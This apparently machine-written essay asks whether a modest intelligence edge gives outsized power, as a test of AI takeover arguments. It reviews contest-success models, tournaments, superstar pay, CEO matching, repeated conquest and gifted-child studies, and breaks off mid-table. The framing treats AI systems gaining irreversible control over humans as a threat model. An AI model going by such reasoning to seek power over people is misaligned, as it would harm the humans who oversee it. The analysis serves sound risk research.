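# How much power a small advantage in intelligence gives in social competition

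## The question and how it can be measured

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could take control from humans assume that a small lead in thinking ability generally becomes a large lead in power when groups compete. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this claim in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that small intellectual advantages "can translate into large practical advantages" and can compound very quickly, and they give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. They also expect AI's advantages to be large, so their argument could hold even if the claim is false. The claim is essential to arguments about AI systems that are only slightly ahead of people or of each other.

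In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that power comes mostly from holding authority and from the trust that gets many people to work with you. Luck, family background and skill at office politics also matter, according to an NZ Herald column on why cleverness barely predicts top incomes.

Both sides are talking about how much more power a little more intelligence brings. *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, a post on an online forum, points out that most arguments for AI catastrophe assume it brings a lot more. If it brought only slightly more, people could stay safe by remaining more numerous and physically stronger than the machines. The post's author had not yet seen anyone try to estimate the relationship. Direct estimates for AI systems are still hard to obtain, but there is a good deal of evidence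 about people.

### Edge, arena and power

A cognitive edge is a difference in thinking ability between competitors. A modest edge means up to about two standard deviations (SD) between people, or one model tier between AI systems. One SD is 15 points on an IQ scale.

One way to gauge an advantage is by what it can make up for. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen has an advantage so enormous that he could give up a rook at the start and still beat almost anyone who is not a master. A moderately better player, they add, usually wins but sometimes makes blunders that the weaker player recognizes. The dispute over small leads concerns moderate advantages like this.

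A competitive arena is any setting where agents want something that they cannot all have, such as a title, a job, a better price or a province. Limiting the question to competition matters because intelligence also helps people who are not competing. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, notes that individual IQ correlates only modestly with individual income, while national IQ correlates strongly with how nations fare. He attributes this to smarter societies cooperating more, saving more and coordinating better. So people can benefit greatly from others' intelligence without gaining power over anybody, and evidence about rival individuals may not apply to rival groups.

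Power is control over resources, institutions or other people's actions. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to do many different things. Control of people and institutions is power-over, and control of resources is mostly power-to. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Most writers use "takeover" to mean something close to this, in which an AI system or a group of them gains control that humans cannot reverse.

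Pay differs from power, though the two often go together. John Wentworth gives two examples in *Three Notions of "Power"*. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. He presumably made a lot of money, but very few people had to obey him. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had vast numbers of people who obeyed him, yet he often sent foreign envoys home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. Money does buy some control, but measuring how much requires separate evidence.

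Control can also come with a position, no matter who fills it. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls this "keyholder" power. In *The Lord of the Rings*, for example, Aragorn rules because he is the heir, and Gandalf could not take his place however clever he was. A small advantage in intelligence may still help someone gain such a position, and researchers can use career records to test whether it does and how often.

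### Steepness and curvature

Returns to ability are convex if each extra unit of ability adds more to the outcome than the last, and concave if it adds less. The numbers below are invented, with the outcome for an average competitor set at 100.

| Edge over an average competitor | Linear | Concave | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 SD | 110 | 120 | 105 |
| 2 SD | 120 | 130 | 120 |
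| 3 SD | 130 | 135 | 150 |

A small edge brings large power only if the returns curve is steep at the competitors' own level, and convexity guarantees this only near the top. In the row for 1 SD, the edge is worth least in the convex column and most in the concave one. If both rivals are already far above average, a further SD is worth 30 points in the convex column and 5 in the concave one. This difference could matter a great deal for two leading AI developers and hardly at all for two ordinary job applicants.

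An advantage compounds over time if the gains it brings now make it larger later. How fast it compounds depends on the gap in growth rates. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 5 percent a year while the other grows 4 percent, the faster one will be about a tenth larger after ten years and will take about 72 years to become twice as large. The advantage in this example compounds so slowly that it is fairly harmless. For the leader to pull away quickly, a small advantage has to produce a large difference in growth rates.

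### Winning, earning and changing the outcome

People in this debate mix up the chance of winning a contest, the reward for winning it, and the effect of the win on the world. These can change in quite different ways as an advantage in intelligence grows. The chance of winning must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100 percent, but rewards have no such limit.

Share trading shows that a small advantage can earn a large reward yet have little effect on the world. Suppose a games company announces that its new console is selling twice as fast as expected. Several trading firms have software that reads the announcement, and the fastest firm buys the cheap shares a few milliseconds before the others. It makes a lot of money, while the second firm, which is almost as fast, makes next to nothing. The reward is therefore an extremely convex function of speed. But without the winner,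 the share price would have reached the same level a few milliseconds later, and the company, its customers and nearly all of its shareholders would never have noticed the difference.

Katja Grace similarly argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that if brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence attorneys, court outcomes may stay much the same. This is only partly reassuring. The effect is flat in the trading case because all the firms want the same thing and push the price to the same level. Two candidates for president, or an AI system and the humans it works for, may want very different things, in which case it matters a lot who wins.

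Conversely, people can have a large effect on the world and gain little from it. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and had almost no control over how it changed the world.

Reward and access to positions of control are easy to confuse, but intelligence could be strongly related to one and only weakly to the other. AI Impacts cites evidence of both kinds to argue that cognitive ability is not a large factor in success. It points to an earnings gap of very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year between people with an IQ of 130 and people of average IQ, and to the fact that elected representatives, who hold positions of control, are only somewhat smarter than average.

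### What a test score measures

Test makers set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and scores follow a bell curve. Someone one standard deviation (SD) above the average, at 115, scores higher than about 84 percent of people, and someone 2 SD above, at 130, scores higher than about 98 percent. An IQ score therefore shows how a person ranks among humans, and converting the gap between two AI models into SDs on this scale requires a lot of guesswork.

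According to *Critical Thinking*, most current intelligence tests cover vocabulary, working memory, spatial skills, analogies, processing speed and some puzzle-like items. When researchers have no IQ scores, they often use college entrance exam scores instead. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, consider the American SAT and ACT reasonably good substitutes.

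None of these tests measures thinking ability alone. *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems* (Jacob and Rothstein, 2016) treats every cognitive score as a measure of what a person can do on the day, which depends on innate ability, schooling, health and mood. IQ scores rise with years of school, for example. Borghans and colleagues (2016) found that personality also influences all the standard measures to some degree, and that this is partly why grades and achievement tests predict life outcomes better than "pure" intelligence tests. So some of the apparent benefit of intelligence in the data is probably due to diligence. Analogies and number puzzles also don't directly test whether a person can win trust or wants power.

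Of the outcomes used to test how well intelligence scores predict success, job performance, usually as rated by supervisors, has the longest record. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that hundreds of studies up to the 1960s found correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between IQ and job performance. Later researchers reanalysed the same data, correcting for measurement error and for the narrow range of people in the samples, and got about 0.50. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, urge considerable caution about the corrected figure.

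A correlation between test scores and job performance is easier to understand as the chance that the higher scorer performs better. If both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.25, a worker who scores 1 SD above average will outperform a worker with an average score about 57 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.50, the generous estimate, the figure is 66 percent. For a worker who scores 2 SD above average, the figures are 64 and 79 percent.

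### Why the scale matters

Whether a curve bends up or down depends partly on the units. Suppose that a person of average ability earns €40,000 a year and that each further SD of ability raises pay by 20 percent. Pay then rises to €48,000, €57,600 and €69,120, and the curve is convex because the steps grow from €8,000 to €9,600 to €11,520. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes take up equal space, the same figures form a straight line. If pay depended only on ability, the same three steps would take a person from the middle of the pay distribution to the 84th percentile, the 98th and then just short of the 100th. Those are gains of 34, 14 and 2 points, so the curve is strongly concave when pay is measured by rank.

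Real data show a similar pattern. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) matches the test scores of Finnish military conscripts with their earnings at ages 35 to 45. With percentiles on both axes, the line is almost straight from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability and steepens slightly above that. The steepening is clearer when earnings are plotted in euros. The euro curve may be too flat at the top, because the wage data replace every wage in the top percentile with a single middle value.

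The right scale depends on the purpose. Euros are useful for measuring what someone can buy, and ranks are useful for a competition that rewards people by rank. For control, the share of the total often matters most, since a candidate with 51 percent of the votes can win full control of an office.

The ability axis has its own problem, which is harder to solve. Test scores rank people, but the test maker largely chooses the size of the gaps between them. Jacob and Rothstein describe a test of three skills: reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading fluently. Each skill adds one point, although the step to fluent reading is surely much bigger than the step before it. Similarly, nobody knows whether going from 700 to 750 on the SAT takes as much extra ability as going from 400 to 450. If it takes more, then part of any upward bend at the top comes from the test's scale. Converting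 scores to SDs does not fix this, as Jacob explains in Brookings' *Student test scores*. Tying scores to a later outcome is a partial remedy. Terviö weights the parts of the Finnish test to predict earnings as well as possible, but "ability" then means whatever in the test predicts pay.

Studies can plot average earnings at each level of ability, which shows how much extra pay an advantage in ability tends to bring. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) instead plots average ability at each level of earnings, which shows how able top earners are. The two curves can have different shapes in the same population, because people reach high pay by many routes.

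An outcome can rise faster and faster with intelligence on average, even when intelligence explains little of the variation in that outcome. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, used a British study of people born in one week of 1970 to compare ability at age 10 with household savings at 46. Their simplest model implies a marked upward bend, with average savings of about £30,000 for someone with an average score, £47,000 at 1 SD above it and £72,000 at 2 SD. Yet the model accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in savings, and the bend is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for family background and adult income. The typical household also had far less than these averages, since median savings were £6,000 and the mean was almost £37,000. A small number of rich households can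 produce a curve like this, so it may be a poor guide to how much an advantage in ability helps most people who have one.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show which assumptions make a small advantage valuable, but not which assumptions hold in a given setting. Long-running studies of gifted children record the earnings and positions of people whose advantage is at or above the top of the modest range. Their weakness is that gifted children often differ from others in more than ability. National registers avoid this narrow selection because they cover most men in a birth cohort, and researchers can use them to compare pay with public office as outcomes. But the registers show only what correlates with high scores, which the scores may not cause.

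Chess gives by far the cleanest measure of the chance of winning, but we can learn almost nothing from it about control away from the board. Forecasting is closer to practical life, because good predictions can be worth money. In bargaining and persuasion experiments, researchers can observe one party changing what another does, which is a small-scale form of power-over, but the stakes are usually low and the interaction usually lasts less than an hour. Historical conquests involve control on the largest scale, but nobody tested the intelligence of the conquerors or the conquered, and any difference in thinking came alongside differences in weapons, disease and local allies.

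Nearly all of this evidence compares humans with other humans, so it is most useful for judging small advantages in intelligence and much less useful for judging an AI system far outside the human range.

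## What economic models of contests and superstars predict

Economists often use a single formula for lobbying, lawsuits, strikes and wars. If one side has strength x and its rival has strength y, the first side wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

A contest success function is a formula that turns the strengths of rivals into their chances of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used this one to study lobbying, and Hirshleifer applied it to conflicts in general in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). Strength can be soldiers, money, hours of work or skill, and p can also stand for a share of the prize. The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness, which Hirshleifer calls crucial to the outcome in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning at three levels of m.

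| Lead in strength | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 62% | 87% |
| 20% | 55% | 71% | 97% |
| 30% | 57% | 79% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 67% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A 10 percent lead in strength barely helps at m = 1 but nearly decides the contest at m = 20. When the two sides are about even, each extra 1 percent of strength raises the chance of winning by roughly m/4 percentage points.

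The gains shrink as the lead grows. At m = 20, the first 10 percent of extra strength adds 37 percentage points to the chance of winning, the next adds 10 and the one after that adds 2. Hirshleifer shows that this is a general feature of the formula. If m is 1 or less, the gains shrink from the start. If m is higher, they grow at first but start to shrink before the weaker side catches up. At m = 5, they start to shrink when the weaker side has 92 percent of its rival's strength and a 40 percent chance of winning. So for a side that is already ahead, the chance of winning is always a concave function of strength. A small lead can still matter a great deal, but only because the curve is steep near parity.

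The formula needs a scale with a true zero, such as euros or soldiers. IQ has no true zero, so it makes no sense to say that someone with an IQ of 110 is 10 percent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Hirshleifer also proposed a version that uses the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio. The chance of winning then follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the two sides are equally strong, similar to the curve used in chess's Elo ratings. He expects the ratio version to suit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference version to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, where even a side that does nothing has some chance of winning.

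### What makes a contest decisive

A contest's decisiveness, m, depends mostly on how much luck varies. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) describes a model in which each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor follows one particular distribution, the model gives exactly Tullock's formula, with a higher m when luck varies less. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins.

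In a research race, m can be low even when the winner takes everything. Suppose two firms run experiments to find the best design for a new product, and whichever finds it gets the patent. If one firm runs 110 experiments and the other runs 100, each of the 210 is equally likely to produce the best design, so the first firm wins 110 times in 210, or 52 percent of the time. This is Tullock's formula with m equal to 1, an equivalence that Jia and colleagues credit to Baye and Hoppe.

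Rules can raise or lower m. If a side wins 52.4 percent of single rounds and the match goes to whoever wins most of 101 independent rounds, that side wins about 68 percent of matches, which is like raising m from 1 to about 8. Long trials and long campaigns may favour the abler side for this reason. In several of the models Jia and colleagues survey, an organiser who wants everybody to try hard gives extra weight to the weaker contestant, because a contestant with little chance of winning makes little effort, and the favourite can then relax too.

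Adding rivals lowers the stronger contestant's chance of winning, even if m stays the same. If one of ten contestants is 10 percent stronger than the others, that contestant wins 11 percent of the time at m = 1 and 43 percent at m = 20. With a hundred contestants, the figure at m = 20 is 6 percent, though the strongest contestant is still nearly seven times as likely to win as any single rival.

Nobody seems to have good measurements of m for struggles over power. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, looked for clear evidence on war and found none. They cite the military theorist Clausewitz, who thought that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. If "almost never" means about 6 percent of the time, m is 4, and an army 10 percent larger than its opponent wins 59 percent of battles.

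The formula also takes each side's strength as given, although people choose how hard to fight. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, argue that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The richer side pulls further ahead only if decisiveness is high enough. According to the overview chapter *Economics of Conflict*, a party's share of output or power can even fall as it becomes more productive at things other than fighting, because it gives up more output for each hour it spends fighting and so may fight less than its rival.

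### Prizes that depend on rank

A small edge may also matter because the prize is large. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) studies competitions that reward people by rank rather than by output. In the basic model, two workers compete for two prizes that the firm fixes in advance. Each worker's output over a career is the sum of skill and luck, and the worker with the higher output gets the larger prize, whether the margin is €1 or €100,000.

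A worker who wins by €1 does get an enormous return to a tiny edge, but a worker choosing how much skill to acquire cannot know how the luck will fall. Suppose each worker's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of €100,000. In the model, the best gap between the prizes is 2√π times that, or about €354,000. A worker with €10,000 more skill than the rival wins 52.8 percent of the time, rather than 50 percent. The extra 2.8 percentage points are worth 2.8 percent of €354,000, or about €10,000. So the expected reward for the extra skill is the same as under a piece rate, where the firm pays workers the value of what they produce.

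The two results fit together because the best prize gap grows with the amount of luck. When luck matters more, an edge in skill changes the odds of winning less, so the firm has to offer a bigger gap to motivate workers to acquire skill. A large difference in pay is therefore poor evidence of a large difference in ability. In the basic model, the two workers end up with identical skill, and luck alone decides who gets the larger prize.

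Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills cannot have tripled overnight. The president's salary is useful to the firm mainly because it makes all the junior managers work harder for years in the hope of getting it. Lazear and Rosen expect firms to use such contests where output is hard to measure, as with executives, and piece rates where it is easy, as with salespeople.

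The new president also gets to run the company, so a tiny difference in performance can decide who controls a large organisation. A small edge can therefore bring a lot of power. However, a rival of nearly equal ability had nearly the same chance of getting the job, and would have had the same power in it.

### Superstars and the spread of television

In a superstar market, a single seller can serve very many buyers, so slightly better sellers earn far more. Sherwin Rosen, who also co-developed the tournament model, set out the theory in a separate 1981 article. It requires that buyers not regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent performance, and that the best performers can reach more people cheaply.

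Suppose people would each pay 5 cents more to see the best comedian in town than the second best. In a hall with 300 seats, that preference is worth €15 a night. On a television channel with a million viewers, it is worth €50,000, even though the comedians' abilities and people's opinions of them are the same. The second-best comedian may also lose work, because one broadcast can replace shows by different comedians in many halls.

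This theory is hard to test by comparing talent with pay, because nobody has a good numerical scale for talent. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) avoided the problem by examining how entertainers' pay changed when television suddenly enlarged their audiences. Early American stations mostly had to film live and close to their antennas, so each new station gave local performers a much larger audience than the few hundred people who could watch them in person. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, and compared changes in the markets that got stations with changes in those that did not.

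Each local television station raised the share of entertainers among the top 1 percent of American earners by 4 percentage points, from a base of 4 percent. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The share fell at every level between the 25th and 90th percentiles, while the share in low-paid work rose. Employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent in areas that could receive a television signal. The theory predicts this pattern of large gains at the very top and losses for most of the performers just below.

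Stations might simply have opened in places where top pay was going to rise anyway, but three checks make this unlikely:

- In 1948 the regulator froze all new licences for four years after finding an error in its model of signal interference. Places that narrowly missed getting a station because of the freeze showed no rise in top pay.
- Doctors, engineers and managers in the places that did get stations showed no rise either.
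- After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, studios no longer had to film locally, and by 1970 the local effect had disappeared.

Koenig also found that performers moving between areas could explain at most a quarter of the result. About 60 percent of the later television stars were in the top tenth of earners in 1940, so television mostly multiplied the pay of people who were already doing well. The study is good evidence that a bigger market makes pay rise more steeply toward the top. It has no measure of talent, so it cannot show how much the stars and the other performers differed in talent. Koenig expects weak superstar effects, or none, in work where one person can easily replace another.

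A star's position may be fragile. One of Koenig's examples is Korla Pandit, an organist whom readers of a Los Angeles television guide voted the local personality most deserving of national recognition. He did not become famous nationally, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings. Despite his popularity, he could not stop filming from moving elsewhere or keep audiences watching him.

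### Matching chief executives to firms

By the same reasoning, small differences in talent among chief executives (CEOs) can produce very large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier estimate in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) that replacing the 250th most talented CEO with the most talented one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016 percent. Yet in the same calculation, the top CEO earns more than six times as much as number 250.

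A CEO's talent affects the whole firm. In the model, a better CEO raises the value of any firm by the same percentage, so a 0.016 percent increase is worth $1.6 million to a firm worth $10 billion and $80 million to a firm worth $500 billion. The largest firms can therefore outbid the others for the best CEOs. In equilibrium, the most talented CEO runs the largest firm, and so on down the ranking. At each step up the ranking, pay rises by the gap in talent between the two CEOs multiplied by the size of the firm at that step.

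In an invented example, three firms are worth €10 billion, €50 billion and €100 billion. Ana runs the smallest for €1 million a year, Ben runs the middle one and Cleo runs the largest. Ben would add 0.01 percent more to any firm's value than Ana would, and Cleo would add 0.01 percent more than Ben. Ben would therefore be worth €1 million more than Ana to the smallest firm, so his own firm has to pay him at least €2 million to keep him. Cleo would be worth €5 million more than Ben to the middle firm, so the largest firm has to pay her at least €7 million. She earns at least seven times as much as Ana, although she would add only 0.02 percent more to a firm's value.

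In Gabaix and Landier's model, if every firm grows sixfold, CEO pay also grows sixfold, even if the CEOs are no better than before. They use this to explain why the pay of American CEOs rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, when the market value of large firms also rose sixfold.

Other economists explain much of the rise as rent, meaning pay beyond what a competitive market would require. In this view, CEOs have enough influence over their boards to raise their own pay, and they use stock options to disguise the increase. Gabaix and Landier accept that this happens and probably explains some of the most extreme cases. But they doubt that it explains the general rise because, taken literally, it would mean that the average CEO steals about 80 percent of their pay. The two explanations can also interact in their model. If a few badly governed firms overpay, other firms have to pay more to keep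 their CEOs, which can raise all CEOs' pay by a large amount.

Nobody measured the CEOs' talent directly, which is a more basic weakness. The estimate of 0.016 percent was inferred from pay and firm size, on the assumption that firms compete freely for CEOs. If part of the pay gap is rent, the real talent gap is even smaller. "Talent" also means anything that raises a firm's value, possibly including a gift for impressing investors, so the figure is weak evidence about intelligence. Studies that compare CEOs' test scores with their positions give more direct evidence.

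In the model, the most talented CEO runs the largest firm and so has more control as well as more pay. Two things limit what this means for power. The model's estimate is that the 250th-largest firm would gain almost nothing by having the top CEO in charge instead, so the choice of CEO hardly affects how the firm performs. And with gaps in talent this small, boards could easily rank CEOs in the wrong order. The model matches CEOs to firms by expected talent, judged from their track records, and a little luck in a track record could move a CEO up or down many places.

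### Repeated contests

So far each contest has happened once. If two rivals meet again and again and the winner keeps the gains, a small edge per round can become a very large edge overall. The standard mathematics for this is the gambler's-ruin formula. Suppose that two sides stake one unit each in every round until one of them has everything. A side that starts with a of the N units in existence wins outright with probability

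P = (1 − r^a) / (1 − r^N)

where r is its chance of losing a round divided by its chance of winning one. A side with a 10 percent lead in strength at m = 1 wins 52.4 percent of rounds, which makes r equal to 1/1.1, or 0.909. If it starts with 10 units against 990, it ends up with everything about 61 percent of the time. With no edge it would do so only 1 percent of the time.

A side with this edge and a very rich opponent has a 0.909 chance of ever falling one unit below where it started. If it starts with 10 units, it must fall by one unit ten times to go bankrupt, so its chance of bankruptcy is 0.909 to the tenth power, or 0.39. Nearly all of the danger comes early, while its stake is still small. If it started with 50 units, it would win 99 percent of the time.

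This is the strongest theoretical case that small advantages turn into large power, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Conditions for the side with 10 units of 1,000 | Chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 52.4% per round, stakes of 1 unit | 61% |
| Stakes of 5 units | 17% |
| Stakes of 10 units | 9% |
| Stakes as much as it can each round | 1.4% |
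| Edge disappears once it holds 100 units | 6% |
| One battle with everything, m = 1 | 1.1% |

Small stakes matter most because they let the weaker side survive bad luck long enough to benefit from its edge. A country that risks its whole army in each battle, or a politician whose career depends on one election, is much closer to the lower rows. Small stakes also make the process slow. With stakes of one unit, winning everything takes about 20,500 rounds on average, or almost 400 years at one round a week.

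The rounds must also be independent. If ten rounds in a row share a cause, such as a drought or a flawed plan, they may all come out the same way. They are then equivalent to a single round played for 10 units, and the chance falls from 61 percent to 9 percent.

The formula also leaves out learning. In real competition, a rival who keeps losing is likely to copy what works. If the smaller side loses its edge once it has 100 units, it still has a 61 percent chance of reaching that point, but then only a 1 in 10 chance of winning the rest. Learning could also help the side that is ahead, if it learns more from winning than its rival does from losing.

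Finally, the formula applies only if a side's resources don't affect its chance of winning each round. A side with 10 units has the same 52.4 percent chance per round as it would with 900. This is reasonable for a card game, but in most struggles for power, having more resources makes a side stronger. If the two sides fight one battle with everything they have, and skill makes each of the smaller side's units 10 percent more effective, its strength is 11 against 990. It wins about 1.1 percent of the time at m = 1 and about 0.01 percent at m = 2. A more decisive contest helps whichever side is stronger overall, even if the other side is more intelligent.

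### Coalitions and the costs of fighting

The more decisive a contest is, the more a small advantage helps against one rival and the less it helps against two who pool their strength. At m = 20, a side that is 10 percent stronger than each of its rivals beats any one of them 87 percent of the time, but its chance of beating two together is about 6 in a million. At m = 1, its chance falls only from 52 to 35 percent when two rivals combine.

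Dziubiński and colleagues model repeated wars between neighbouring kingdoms, whose rulers take turns to attack or stay at peace. The winner of each war takes all of the loser's land and resources. They prove that if m is above 1 and there are at least three rulers, each will attack as soon as possible, and the fighting will continue until one ruler has everything. Even the poorest ruler attacks, because waiting would mean facing a larger enemy later.

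The timing of an attack can matter more than a modest edge. Suppose m is 2 and one kingdom has 1.1 units of resources while two others have 1 unit each. If the kingdom with 1.1 attacks the others one after the other, it wins everything 45 percent of the time. If the other two fight each other first, it faces a winner with 2 units and wins 23 percent of the time.

The result changes when the other rulers can join forces against an attacker. For large m, Dziubiński and colleagues find that when anyone can ally with anyone, a single ruler takes over only if it already has more than half of all the resources. A small lead over each rival is then worth very little. But the allies have to be able to reach each other. Suppose 101 kingdoms lie in a line, and the middle one has 51 units while the others have 1 each. The middle kingdom holds only about a third of all the resources, but it splits its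 rivals into two groups with 50 units each, and neither group is strong enough to stop it.

Losses in war also protect rivals who are nearly equal. If each war destroys 20 percent of the two sides' combined resources, a ruler with 1.1 units who attacks a ruler with 1 unit would have only 1.68 units after winning. At m = 5 the attacker's chance of winning is 62 percent, so the expected result is 1.04 units, less than the attacker started with. At m = 20 the expected result is 1.46 units, and the attack is worthwhile. Attacking a very small kingdom is pointless for the same reason, since the war would destroy more than the attacker could gain. A small state that lies between two large ones can therefore keep them from fighting each other.

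### When power grows faster than ability

Pay is convex in these models when a single position or seller affects a lot of value. That value comes from the size of the audience or the firm, and the people who provide it can usually take it away. Viewers can change channels, for example, and boards can dismiss CEOs. For power to be convex too, winning usually has to make the next win easier, and the losers must be unable to prevent this.

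This can happen through seizure, as in the model of conquest, where the winner takes the rival's means of fighting. The outcome again depends heavily on decisiveness. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that a system of independent rivals can last only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly. In the model of Dziubiński and colleagues, very low decisiveness (m) makes the rulers' expected resources nearly equal in the long run, whatever they started with.

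Power can also concentrate because competitors who fall behind try less hard. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families that compete over many generations for resources. They consume these resources, so the winner does not take the losers' power. Each generation inherits some power and decides how much more to build. Extra power is worth most to families that are closely matched with their opponents, so those who fall behind invest less and fall further behind. In the model, power can remain evenly shared in small societies, but in large enough ones it always ends up with one family or a few.

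This is nearly the opposite of the paradox of power, in which the poorer side fights harder. The two results differ partly because they use different contest success functions. In the ratio version, a side that makes no effort loses everything to any opponent who makes some, so nobody gives up completely, while in the difference version giving up can be sensible. Hirshleifer gives an example in which two equally capable sides get very unequal results only because the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 and gets 93 percent of the prize, while the other spends nothing and keeps 7 percent.

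Theory supports the claim that a modest edge in intelligence brings disproportionate power when contests are decisive, winners can use their gains in the next contest, and rivals cannot combine, catch up or leave. If customers or employers pay for ability and can still replace the person they pay, theory supports only disproportionate pay.

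## What became of exceptionally gifted children

Psychologists have followed several thousand gifted children into middle age. Few people have a larger advantage in intelligence, so if intelligence reliably brings higher pay or power, these children's careers should show it.

Lewis Terman launched the first large study of gifted children in 1920, with 1,528 children who mostly had IQs of about 140 or more. About 1 percent of Americans earn a doctorate, but 27 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women in Terman's group did, according to Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*. Terman also tested and rejected two boys, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who later won Nobel Prizes. Wai and Brown (2021) note in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* that some scholars see his study as a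 sign that high ability does not guarantee eminence. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argue in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006) that Terman's test was highly verbal and that a mathematics test would undoubtedly have identified both boys.

### A harder test for younger children

Lubinski and Benbow direct the best-known modern study, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Stanley could not rely on ordinary school tests to tell very able children apart, because the tests are so easy for them that they score near the maximum. A child who is one in a hundred gets about the same score as a child who is one in ten thousand.

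His solution was to let children who scored in the top 3 percent on a school test take the SAT, a college entrance exam, before they turned 13. Few of them had studied algebra, but their scores varied as widely as those of high school students. A 500 on the mathematics section put a child in about the top 1 in 200 for that age, and a 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. SMPY now follows more than 5,000 people in five cohorts, one of them made up of graduate students at leading American science departments.

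The differences among these children were often modest. On a bell curve, the cut-offs for the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000 are only 1.4 standard deviations apart. Comparing children within SMPY therefore shows how much a modest advantage matters among people who are all far ahead of most others.

### Differences within the top 1 percent

In the main comparison, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) took 1,243 boys and 732 girls in the top 1 percent for mathematical ability and compared the careers of the top and bottom quarters about 20 years later. The bottom quarter had averaged 455 on the mathematics section of the SAT, and the top quarter 620. If ability follows a bell curve, the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent differ by about 0.7 SD, or 11 IQ points.

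Lubinski and colleagues report that the top quarter earned significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities. They do not list income among the significant differences, but they set the bar for a high income at only the median for the participant's sex. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) describe a larger comparison of more than 2,300 participants that used mathematics and verbal scores together. In that comparison, the top quarter was also more likely to have an income in the top 5 percent of the country.

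In SMPY's 20-year surveys, 30 percent of those who had scored at least 500 on either section earned a doctorate, compared with 50 percent of those who had scored at least 700. An odds ratio is a convenient measure of this gap. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds of earning a doctorate were 0.43 in the first group and 1 in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.3.

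A straight line fits any two points, so it takes at least three groups to show whether the curve bends. The table compares three cohorts, which is enough for a rough answer, using Lubinski and Benbow's figures for men at about age 33.

| Cohort (selection) | Mean SAT mathematics score by age 13 | Any doctorate | Doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or physical science |
|---|---|---|---|
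| 1 (top 1 in 100) | 537 | 26% | 6% |
| 2 (top 1 in 200) | 567 | 31% | 13% |
| 3 (top 1 in 10,000) | 729 | 50% | 28% |

The share of people who earned doctorates rises by 1.6 percentage points for each extra 10 SAT points between the first and second cohorts, and by 1.2 percentage points between the second and third. So the share keeps rising within the top 1 percent, but not at an increasing rate. The cohorts also differ in more than ability. Women in the second cohort scored only 14 points higher on the SAT than women in the first, yet 32 percent of them earned doctorates, compared with 21 percent in the first.

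### One child in ten thousand

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) studied 320 SMPY participants who reached the 1-in-10,000 level in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, checked whether the participants' success was a fluke by tracing 259 equally able children from a separate talent search at Duke University. The 2021 review compares the two groups.

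| Outcome by about age 40 | SMPY (320) | Duke (259) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
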